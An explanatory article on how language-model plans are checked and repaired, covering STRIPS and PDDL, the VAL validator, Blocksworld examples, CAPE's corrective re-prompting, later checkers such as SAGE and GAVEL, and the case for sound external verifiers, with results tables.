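# Correcting language-model plans with error feedback, and detecting plan errors without it

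## Plans, preconditions and plan validators

In planning with language models, a large language model (a program trained to predict text, such as GPT-4 or Gemini) receives a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, then writes a plan, a sequence of actions meant to get from the starting state to the goal. Such plans often contain an action that is impossible at that point, like putting a cup into a cupboard that is still shut. One remedy is to run or check the plan, describe the failure in a message, and ask the model again with the message attached. Researchers call this re-prompting, or sometimes backprompting. It works only if something detects the failure, and researchers disagree about whether this takes a separate program or the model can do it itself.

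Some language models fail at planning far more often than others. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced the test suite *PlanBench* and later used it to test GPT-4, which produced a correct plan for 206 of 600 small block-stacking problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set far harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best conventional planning program, given half an hour per task, solved 234. Because a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to work, Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a checking program and discarded the ones that failed.

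### States, actions and goals

The formal vocabulary goes back to the problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes, at the research institute SRI, described in *STRIPS* (1970). Basic planning of this kind is still called STRIPS planning. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the list is false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a condition on the final state.

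Blocksworld, the standard test domain, has some blocks, a table, and one hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose the starting state contains six facts: block C is on block A, A is on the table, block B is on the table, C is clear, B is clear, and the hand is empty. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. The goal is a single fact, that A is on B, so it does not matter where C ends up.

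The domain has four actions. Their definitions here follow the version that Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave to their models in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; hand is empty |
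| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |

Picking up a block from the table and unstacking it from another block are separate actions, so "Pick up C" is impossible in the starting state, where C is on A. A person would hardly notice the slip. Bohnet and colleagues print a transcript in which the model makes this mistake, trying to pick up a block that rests on another one.

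In symbols, write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, and add(a) and del(a) for the facts it makes true and false. The action can happen in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the state that follows is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Researchers usually write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues defined it in *PDDL* (1998) as the problem language for a planning competition that year. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the actions and the kinds of fact. In this file, the precondition for picking up a block is `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block. The task file lists the particular blocks, the starting state and the goal, here `(on A B)`.

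### Stepping through a plan

A validator is a program that takes the two files and a plan and checks whether the plan succeeds. The usual one for PDDL is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For plain actions like the ones above, the validator starts from the initial state and checks the preconditions of each action in turn. If any is false, it stops and rejects the plan. Otherwise, it deletes and adds the facts that the action changes and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

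Howey and colleagues distinguish two properties that this procedure tests. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when the action is applied. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. Three plans for the example show the difference.

**Plan 1: pick up A, stack A on B.** This is the obvious plan for anyone who has overlooked C. Picking up A requires that A be on the table (it is), that the hand be empty (it is) and that A be clear, which it is not. The check ends at the first action and the state never changes. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, turned VAL's output into English sentences for the model to read, and in their style the message would be:

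> The plan is invalid. The action at step 1 has an unmet precondition: pick up A. The unmet precondition is: A is clear.

**Plan 2: unstack C from A, put down C.** Both actions work. Afterwards all three blocks stand on the table, and A is not on B. The message changes accordingly:

> The plan is invalid. Every action can be carried out, but the goal is not reached. The unmet goal is: A is on B.

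**Plan 3** is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, and stack A on B. Its first two steps make up Plan 2, so one table covers both plans.

| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table; A and B clear |
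| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A clear; A on the table; hand empty | Hand holds A; B and C on the table; B and C clear |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B clear | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |

The final state contains the goal fact, and the validator reports that the plan is valid.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean. Experimenters make use of that in Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the names. In the version that Stechly and colleagues used, "pick up" becomes "attack", "clear" becomes "province" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Plan 1 still fails, now because A lacks province. The renaming doesn't affect a validator, but it removes any help a language model got from knowledge of blocks and hands.

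### Verdict, location and cause

The message for Plan 1 contains a verdict (the plan fails), a location (step 1) and a cause (A is not clear). An outside source might supply only some of these.

Howey and colleagues explain that VAL by default reports only that a plan has failed. A more verbose setting identifies the failing actions, but they considered this still of limited use because a factory machine, for example, may have a long list of conditions for starting up and fail only because nobody has switched it on. So they added an advice system that picks out the unsatisfied parts of a compound precondition. For "pick up A", it would leave out the conditions about the table and the empty hand and return one instruction, to make "A is clear" true.

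The advice doesn't specify which action would make that fact true. Three of the four Blocksworld actions can make a block clear (putting it down, stacking it somewhere, or unstacking whatever is on top of it), but only the last helps here. If a model responds by inserting "unstack C from A" at the front of Plan 1, the new plan fails at step 2 because the hand is holding C and cannot pick up A. Although each message is correct, it takes a second round of feedback to get C onto the table. Howey and colleagues note that turning advice into a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

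A validator locates the step at which a rule breaks, which may come well after the step that needs changing. In the plan "unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on B", the first three actions succeed and the fourth fails because B is not clear. A validator will report step 4, but the mistake was at step 2, where C should have gone on the table. Plan 2 has no faulty step to report, so the message can give only a verdict and the missing goal fact.

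Experiments on re-prompting vary these ingredients. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, compared a bare verdict, a message with the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions (or the unmet goals, if every action works), and a message listing every error in the plan. Listing every error requires a convention for checking the steps after an impossible one. In an example from Stechly and colleagues, a plan fails at step 7 because the red block is not clear and so cannot be picked up. The full message also lists an error at step 8, which stacks the red block on the orange one, but the only reason given is that the orange block is covered. This treats the red block as already in the hand, as if step 7 had worked. Under that convention, Plan 1 contains one error rather than two.

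The same three ingredients can also be used to test the model. In one *PlanBench* test, the model must classify a plan as valid or invalid. If it classifies the plan as invalid, it must also identify either the first impossible action and one of its unmet preconditions, or an unmet goal condition. A model can correctly reject a plan but misidentify the flaw, so a score based only on verdicts can miss these errors.

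### Simulators and validators

Many of the programs that supply error messages are simulators rather than validators. A simulator, such as a virtual household, carries out actions one at a time and refuses impossible ones. Like a PDDL domain file, it defines what each action requires and does, and it also tracks the current state. But it typically lacks the formal goal found in a PDDL task file. The task is given as a phrase like "make breakfast", and no formal condition defines when breakfast is made.

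| | Simulator with no formal goal | Validator with the goal A on B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Refuses step 1: A is not clear | Invalid: at step 1, A is not clear |
| Plan 2 | Runs both steps, no error | Invalid: A is not on B |
| Plan 3 | Runs all four steps, no error | Valid |

The two programs give the same information on Plan 1 but differ on Plan 2, which the simulator cannot distinguish from Plan 3. A model that receives errors only for refused actions therefore has no signal that it stopped too early or did something harmless but irrelevant. Even an empty plan passes, since it has no preconditions to violate. Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, took their error messages from a household simulator of this sort and had people judge whether the resulting plans did the task. A high rate of executable plans therefore doesn't imply a high rate of valid plans, and only a source with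 access to the goal can measure validity.

Papers often call either kind of program an oracle, an outside source whose verdict they treat as correct. "Sound verifier" is narrower and means a checker that never accepts an invalid plan under the rules it has been given. Accepting Plan 2 as a solution would be a false positive, and rejecting Plan 3 would be a false negative. In the experiments with VAL, the validator is the sound verifier and makes neither mistake. However, somebody must first write the actions and the goal in a formal language. Howey and colleagues, who were helping to plan operations for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, acknowledged that some goals are hard to write this way because they are political, ambiguous or liable to change.

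Researchers disagree about what a language model can do with these signals and whether it needs them. Raman and colleagues represent the view that models can use error messages to repair their plans. A model told which precondition failed can often propose the missing action. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a model is useful for proposing candidate plans, but that only a sound external verifier can assure their correctness. Bohnet and colleagues hold that a capable model can check its own plans by going through the actions one by one, much as VAL does, and revise them without an outside verdict.

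## Repairing plans from error messages

When a language model plans a household task, it mostly goes wrong by leaving steps out. Raman and colleagues tested a planner without error feedback on 100 tasks in each of seven simulated homes, and 192 of the 700 runs hit an error. In 51% of those errors, the simulated person was about to use an object without having picked it up. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* that the instructions people write for each other may also lack common-sense actions, such as opening the fridge before taking something out of it. So a model trained on human text could easily learn that a fridge must be open and still leave out the step of opening it.

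The best reason to expect error messages to work is that each one gives the model a fact about the current situation, which the model can combine with what it has learned about how people handle such situations. The simulator can supply these facts because it tracks what is open and who is holding what.

### Planners before CAPE

That test used the planner built by Huang, Abbeel and colleagues. It is open-loop, meaning the model receives no feedback from execution. GPT-3 or Codex, both early OpenAI models, receives the name of a task such as "make breakfast" and one example of a finished plan, then writes a step in ordinary English. A smaller language model replaces that step with the most similar action that VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, can carry out. The replacement goes into the prompt, so the next step builds on an action the simulator can carry out. Together with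 a better choice of example, this raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79%, though human judges found the plans correct less often. The researchers allowed only one plan per task because they thought repeated trial and error would extract privileged information from the environment, the same information that CAPE depends on.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a system for choosing a kitchen robot's actions, and tests it on 101 real tasks. For each skill, SayCan multiplies the language model's probability that the skill is the right next step by a learned estimate of the chance that it would succeed from the current state. The robot performs the skill with the highest product. If there is no apple in view, "pick up the apple" scores low however sensible it sounds. The estimates steer the robot away from impossible actions, but the language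 model receives no feedback about whether an action failed or why.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added a line of text to the prompt after each action, stating whether the action had succeeded and which objects were present. They ran 120 trials in a real kitchen, and in some of them a person deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the trials, and the version with both kinds of report completed 60.4%, although people supplied the object reports. In a separate demonstration, a robot had to put two blocks in a bowl but could not lift the purple one. Given the hint that the purple block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter block, although its examples included nothing like this.

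### How CAPE builds a corrective prompt

If a gripper slips, trying again may be enough. An action with an unmet precondition will fail every time, and it is this second kind of failure that CAPE (Corrective Actions from Precondition Errors) is for. Raman and colleagues took the open-loop planner and added a check after every step:

1. The planning model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, receives the task and the plan for a similar task. It writes the next step in English.
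2. A second model, Sentence-BERT, converts the English into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the available skills, and the closest skill becomes the proposed action.
3. A program outside both models compares the action's preconditions with the current state.
4. If they all hold, the action joins the plan and the planning model moves on. If not, the program builds a corrective prompt out of the task, the steps so far and the error. The planning model writes a replacement step, which goes through the same mapping and the same check.

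The planning model has no access to the list of skills or their preconditions, so it can use only the error message and the steps it has already written.

One VirtualHome error reports that the character "does not have a free hand" for grabbing something. Sundara Raman, Cohen and colleagues, in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, the workshop version of the CAPE paper from November 2022, print several corrective prompts. In their format, one for this error would look like this:

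```
Task: Set table
Step 1: Walk to kitchen counter
Step 2: Grab plate
Step 3: Grab cup
Step 4: Grab fork
Error: I do not have a free hand. A correct step would be to
```

The text breaks off mid-sentence, so the model will most likely continue it with a repair. The message leaves out what the character is holding. The model has to work that out from steps 2 and 3, then find somewhere to put the plate or the cup, perhaps by walking to the table. VAL's advice leaves out the same kind of information. In one version of CAPE, the prompt also includes three examples of other errors and their corrections. If a robot can detect only that an action failed, CAPE can send a less specific message.

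Sundara Raman and colleagues print an example run in which the task is to put away groceries. The model walks the character to the fridge, opens it, and tries to put the groceries inside. This fails with the error that the character doesn't have the food, so the model adds two steps, walking to the groceries and grabbing them. It then tries "put groceries in folder", which the simulator does not allow. After another error message, the model sends the character to the pantry and puts the groceries there.

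### Matching the model's words to a skill

The folder is a strange place for groceries, and it may have come from the mapping stage, where a sensible phrase can end up as the wrong skill. Raman and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the match. The planning model writes several phrasings of the next step, and the program compares each one with the skills. Let C be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a phrasing and a skill, which runs from −1 to 1. Let P be the average log-probability that the planning model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in the phrasing. P is 0 if the model was certain of every token, and it has no lower limit. The first score, which comes from the open-loop planner, is a weighted sum:

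S_w = C + βP

Here β is a fixed weight, and the method picks the skill with the highest score for any single phrasing. This can go wrong when one term outweighs the other. Suppose β is 0.1. One phrasing matches a skill almost perfectly (C = 0.95), but the model gave it a very low probability (P = −3, or about 5% per token). Another matches a different skill moderately well (C = 0.6) and is the phrasing to which the model gave the highest probability (P = −0.2, or about 82% per token). The sums are 0.65 and 0.58, so the method picks the skill matched by the unlikely phrasing.

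Their replacement multiplies the two quantities after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

S_g = ((C + 1) / 2) × e^P

Now the first phrasing scores about 0.05 and the second about 0.65. A step has to do well on both counts to get a high score. The fixed range also makes it easier to choose a cutoff below which the program rejects a match, which is hard with a sum that has no lower limit.

### Results in VirtualHome and on a robot

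The VirtualHome test used 100 tasks in seven scenes. The robot test used six tasks in two scenes, performed by Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with one arm and 14 skills. Raman and colleagues compared CAPE with three alternatives. The first was the open-loop planner. The second, re-sampling, goes through the next-best actions in order until one is possible and gives up after a fixed number. The third was a version of SayCan with perfect precondition checks in place of its estimates. In the table below, "correct" is the percentage of favourable human judgements, and "fixes" is the average number of re-prompts or re-samples per plan. All the CAPE rows use error messages that give the cause.

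| Method | VirtualHome: executable | Correct | Fixes | Spot: executable | Correct | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planner | 72.52% | 38.15% | – | 41.64% | 16.67% | – |
| Re-sampling | 76.43% | 38.89% | 7.67 | 75.00% | 13.33% | 13.19 |
| SayCan, perfect checks | 100.00% | 28.89% | – | 83.33% | 28.33% | – |
| CAPE, no examples | 98.29% | 42.59% | 0.72 | 100.00% | 31.67% | 1.91 |
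| CAPE, three examples | 98.57% | 47.04% | 0.89 | 100.00% | 45.00% | 2.91 |
| CAPE, three examples, S_g | 96.29% | 49.63% | 1.82 | 100.00% | 50.00% | 2.90 |

The SayCan row is the most relevant to the argument about common sense. In VirtualHome, SayCan's checks guaranteed that every plan would run, but people accepted only 28.89% of the plans. Suppose the model proposes putting milk in a closed fridge. SayCan rules that action out and chooses the most likely action that is possible, which may have nothing to do with milk. Opening the fridge is possible, but the model may not rate it likely enough to be chosen. Raman and colleagues describe plans getting stuck in this way. CAPE keeps the blocked action in the prompt, along with the reason it was blocked, and the model then has to work out what would make the action possible.

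However, the comparison uses a substitute for SayCan rather than the original robot system. VirtualHome has over 50,000 combinations of action and object, so Raman and colleagues scored at most 1,500 of them per step.

Re-sampling needed far more attempts than CAPE and still left about a quarter of plans impossible to run. That failure rate depends on the set-up. In the workshop version, which used 88 tasks, re-sampling reached 96.59% executability, against 98.86% for re-prompting with the cause of the error. People accepted 28.69% of the re-sampled plans and 41.76% of the re-prompted ones. CAPE had the advantage in correctness in both tests, but in the later one it was under four points without the three examples.

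On Spot, the reported improvement of 76.49% over SayCan is relative. Correctness rose by 21.67 percentage points, from 28.33% to 50%. The sample is also tiny. Five annotators judged each plan, so for 12 plans these percentages equal 17 and 30 favourable votes out of 60. The annotators barely agreed on the best CAPE plans, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Without the three examples, the new score raised correctness in VirtualHome to 48.52% but lowered it on Spot to 23.33%, below SayCan. The Spot results do show that CAPE can work outside the simulator, at least if somebody has written down the skills' preconditions and, as Raman and colleagues assumed, the skills themselves don't fail.

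Even the best version had half its plans rejected, while nearly all of them ran.

### Which errors the model repaired

Raman and colleagues sorted VirtualHome's 22 types of precondition error into four levels by how much work a repair takes. They counted an error as resolved if the plan got past the failed step before the next error occurred. The table covers CAPE with three examples and the original score. Its counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages of 396 resolved and 225 unresolved errors.

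| Level | Types | What a repair takes | Example | Resolved | Unresolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Nothing, or an action that is always possible | The character is already sitting | 44 | 7 | 87% |
| 2 | 7 | One action with preconditions of its own | The fridge is not open | 71 | 7 | 91% |
| 3 | 4 | Several actions | The character is not holding the milk | 249 | 160 | 61% |
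| 4 | 4 | Several actions, after working out what is in the way | No free hand | 36 | 52 | 41% |

At least once, the model got past one of the seven error types at level 1, three of the seven at level 2, all four at level 3, and three of the four at level 4. Some of the others may never have come up. This pattern would fit a model that is good at supplying a missing step and worse at reconstructing the state of the room. "The fridge is not open" nearly states its own fix, unlike "No free hand" or the message that there are too many things on the table. Raman and colleagues don't break the counts down by type, so it is unclear how often the model freed a hand in VirtualHome. They do show it freeing the Spot robot's only arm during a task to prepare for a run.

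"Resolved" is generous here, because replacing the blocked action with any other possible action would count, even if it didn't help with the task. This was the only version of CAPE that resolved more errors than it left. The version with the best correctness score resolved 474 errors and failed on 797. Re-sampling resolved 202 and failed on 5,168, so possible actions probably don't turn up just by luck.

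### Checking the plan before anything moves

CAPE finds an error when the agent reaches the faulty step. By then the agent has carried out the earlier steps, and the model can only continue from there. For example, the robot may already be holding a plate it should never have picked up. Two systems from September 2026 check the plan before the agent carries it out.

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) wrote about 250 lines of Python rules that track where the robot has arrived and what it has found, picked up, opened and switched on. To pick something up, the robot must have found it and be holding nothing, so the rules can detect from the plan's text alone that the robot has no free hand. The language model first splits the task into two to five sub-goals and writes a block of steps for each. If a block breaks a rule, the model gets the reason and rewrites that block. If a step fails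 during execution, the program replays the completed steps to work out the current state, and the model rewrites only what remains of that sub-goal.

To test recovery, Bui and colleagues injected one failure per task in AI2-THOR, another household simulator. Every method recovered every time. SAGE needed 1.18 model calls on average, and methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan needed between 2.87 and 3.71. On longer tasks that combined several goals, the saving reached a factor of 3.3. (SAGE is not cheap overall, since it uses about seven times as many tokens as asking for a plan once.)

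The rule checker also blocked 206 impossible actions when placed in front of other planners, across four models and 38 tasks. It raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that simply asks the model for a complete plan. More structured planners gained less, and their gains could have been due to chance. On 305 VirtualHome tasks with an independent scoring system, the checker raised executability by about 3.6 points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, lowered it by 1.5 points for one with 14 billion, and left correctness unchanged.

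*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) often repairs plans without the language model. It represents the home as a graph of rooms, objects and relations such as "inside" and "holding", and simulates the plan on that graph. If the robot tries to grasp something too far away, the violated precondition determines the fix, so the program inserts a step to go there. If the object is in a closed container, the program adds steps to go to the container and open it. It also checks whether the plan meets the goal and whether the robot closed what it opened. The program sends messages back to the model only for problems that the action rules cannot settle.

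Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, so their results are direct evidence of how useful the model's common sense is. They used 100 long household tasks and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: success | Model calls | Qwen3-8B: success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no checking | 21.8% | 1.0 | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Error messages to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
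| Repairs by the program only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Both | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

Error messages alone more than doubled the smaller model's success, which is good evidence that even a weak model can use them. But a program with no common sense did as well or better. Much of what CAPE leaves the planning model to work out, such as walking to an object before grabbing it, follows mechanically from the action definitions.

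The model's knowledge matters more for the procedure itself. In a second test with 500 instructions, Wang and colleagues included a method that derives its plans from the difference between the current graph and the goal graph. It solved 60.2% of them, while GAVEL solved 92.6%. The graph-comparison method failed on exactly those instructions where something had to end up cooked, washed or dried. To wash a plate, for example, the robot must run the dishwasher, and that step can't be derived from the difference between the two graphs.

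Stronger models still needed the checking. On 100 of those instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 38.6% of the time, while both exceeded 99% with GAVEL. Planning took hardly any longer with GAVEL, so the first plan presumably needed only repairs that the program could make. Wang and colleagues did not test these two models with error messages alone, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes the models would have repaired themselves.

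### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and a plan may take shape, break and recover several times on the way. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, a paper from October 2026, run VAL on these unfinished plans. Whenever the model writes a word like "wait" or "alternatively", the program pauses it and saves its state. On a side branch, the same model writes down the plan that its reasoning so far implies, and VAL checks it. The program then does one of four things:

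- If the plan is valid, it stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan is executable but doesn't reach the goal yet, it lets the model continue.
- If an action is impossible, it adds VAL's error message to the reasoning.
- If the same error persists over three checks in a row, it tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

Stopping early matters because models sometimes produce a valid plan and then replace it with a wrong one. In Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by lift, a model with 32 billion parameters had already produced a valid plan in 84.4% of the cases where its final answer was wrong.

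Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 PDDL problems from five domains, including Blocksworld. They compared the percentage of valid plans produced with checks during reasoning to the percentage produced with ordinary re-prompting, in which VAL checks only the finished plan and the model gets up to three rounds.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
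|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Re-prompting after a finished plan | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checks during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Neither timing is clearly better by itself, but combining them beat re-prompting at every model size and used fewer tokens. Messages during reasoning also sped up repairs. The largest model took an average of 1.99 further checks to get from an impossible plan to an executable one, down from 3.88 without messages. A correct message helps only if the model can act on it. The smallest model received the same accurate messages from VAL but still failed on four problems out of five. Xu and colleagues describe models that repeat one mistake until the budget runs out, such as moving a block before clearing the one on top of it.

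The side branch is also a weak point. Xu and colleagues compared its plans with their own reading of the model's reasoning at 128 checkpoints, and the two agreed 87.5% of the time. VAL therefore sometimes checks a plan that differs from the one in the model's reasoning.

In VirtualHome, checks during reasoning raised the middle model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and adding re-prompting raised it to 69%, using more than six times the tokens of a single attempt. These results are more relevant than the PDDL results for deciding whether to use such a method, because Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 of the PDDL problems. VirtualHome has a program that can check plans but no ready-made planner that can write them, so a model that can use error messages to repair plans is useful there.

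## The case for a sound external verifier

In most of these systems, a program outside the language model checks whether an action or a plan works. Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and others at Arizona State University argue that the model should not do this checking itself.

### Planning as approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model can therefore combine pieces of many plans into a new one, but it can also get a piece wrong.

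He divides planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist and what they require, information that people have described at length on the web. The second is ordering the actions so that no step ruins the conditions for another. A model that can do only the first can write a convincing wedding plan, but its mistakes may not show until someone tries to carry out the plan.

His main evidence comes from tests that rename the terms in a planning problem. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems when given the rules but no example plan. It solved one when the terms had misleading names, a version called Mystery Blocksworld, and none when the names were random strings of letters and digits, so the misleading words can't be the whole explanation. The best result on Mystery Blocksworld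 was 54 of 600, with a worked example that tracked the state after every action. Renaming makes no difference to conventional planning programs, but GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar words. One would expect this of retrieval, though the test doesn't show what the model was doing internally.

A model that plans badly might still be able to check a plan, since checking is usually easier than solving. VAL checks a Blocksworld plan in one pass, whereas finding a plan may require searching a great many sequences of actions. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, however long it takes to find one.

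Kambhampati objects that this comparison concerns the work two procedures require, but a model that retrieves its answers carries out neither, so its verdict of "valid" or "invalid" is another guess. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* adds that there is no reason to expect relevant criticism from models unless they have been trained on corrections as well as correct answers.

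This removes one reason for optimism, but doesn't show that models check plans badly. It also depends on the retrieval description being right. If a model writes out the state after each action and compares it with the next action's preconditions, it is following something close to VAL's procedure, and the usual argument about checking would apply again.

Kambhampati also offers an explanation for earlier reports that self-critique works. Some came from tasks like essay writing, which have no formal test of whether the criticism was right. In others, a simulator rather than the model judged the answers.

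### The LLM-Modulo framework

The constructive half of the position is LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model writes a candidate plan for a problem and a bank of other programs, called critics, judges it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every precondition holds or whether the plan stays within a budget. VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences, and may be language models. If a critic needs the plan in a different format, a language model can translate it.

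A controller collects the objections and turns them into the next prompt. It might send one objection at a time, summarise them all, or ask for a different kind of plan to steer the model away from a bad idea. The loop returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it.

People help write the rules once for each domain and clarify the goal once for each problem, but they stay out of the feedback loop because someone who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the model towards it. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

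The loop is sound, meaning that any plan it returns satisfies the constraints that its hard critics check, however bad the model is. It isn't guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, a property called completeness, because that depends on the model eventually proposing one. With a poor model, the loop will use up its attempts and return nothing.

LLM-Modulo's designers acknowledge that a conventional planner, if it can solve the problem, may do so with a tiny fraction of the resources. They intend the framework for problems that don't fit a planner's formal language, and they argue that critics are easier to combine than planners. They modelled it on space-mission planning at NASA, where several specialists each inspect a plan and report that they have no objection from their own point of view.

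They also tried it on travel planning, with critics that checked requirements such as the user's budget. The best earlier method had produced acceptable plans only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten rounds of criticism raised that rate about sixfold, which still left the great majority of requests unsolved.

### Comparing VAL with GPT-4 as the checker

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues ran the first test of re-prompting with VAL in May 2023, before the framework had been set out in full. They took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed from each of three domains. One domain was Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. They checked each new plan with VAL and sent its error message back to GPT-4, for up to 15 rounds.

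| Domain | Solved at first attempt | Failed problems later solved | Average rounds, if solved | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.68 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 3.31 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 | 14% |

The last column combines the other results, on the assumption that the 50 failures were typical. Mystery Blocksworld shows the limit of the method, because GPT-4 seldom proposed a plan there that VAL could accept, even though VAL's verdicts were as accurate as in the other two domains.

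Later that year, Valmeekam and colleagues compared whole planning loops on 100 new Blocksworld problems, with GPT-4 writing all the plans. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in one attempt. With up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 55% when a second GPT-4 prompt checked the plans and 88% when VAL checked them.

Self-critique raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, although the extra attempts may account for some of that. More seriously, the GPT-4 checker accepted 92 plans, including 38 of the 45 that were invalid. A robot that carried out every accepted plan would have failed on about two in five. With the VAL loop, a user would know which 12 problems remained unsolved.

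Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, use the same figures to assess the value of the GPT-4 check. As a final inspection of those 100 plans, it would block seven invalid plans and one valid one. Whether that justifies 100 extra model calls depends on how much harm an invalid plan does.

Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to four domains, with 100 problems in each. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Short programs can check answers to both exactly. The last column below shows the results when the checker reports the first error it finds.

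| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

The sound verifier did best in every row. The evidence that self-critique lowers accuracy is less consistent. Accuracy fell by only two problems out of 100 in Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance, and it rose in Blocksworld. The only clear collapse was in graph colouring, where the checker rejected nearly every correct colouring, so GPT-4 would find a solution, discard it, and often finish with something worse. This can't happen with a sound verifier that also accepts every correct answer, because the loop stops at the first correct answer.

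The two columns on the right show results with both error messages and up to 15 attempts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the messages. Stechly and colleagues found that much of the improvement remained when the model made repeated attempts without error messages and a sound verifier picked out a correct one.

### How a checker's errors add up

A little probability explains why false positives are so damaging. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has probability p of being valid. The checker accepts an invalid plan with probability f, the false-positive rate, and rejects a valid one with probability n, the false-negative rate. In any round, the chance that the plan is valid and the checker accepts it is p(1 − n). The chance that the plan is invalid and the checker accepts it anyway is (1 − p)f. Hence

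valid share of accepted plans = p(1 − n) / (p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f).

GPT-4's first-attempt success rate on Blocksworld gives p = 0.4. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a checker on 500 Blocksworld plans and measured n = 0.155 and f = 0.186. At these rates, 400 of 1,000 attempts would be valid, and the checker would accept 338 of them, along with about 112 of the 600 invalid ones. About 75% of the 450 accepted plans would be valid.

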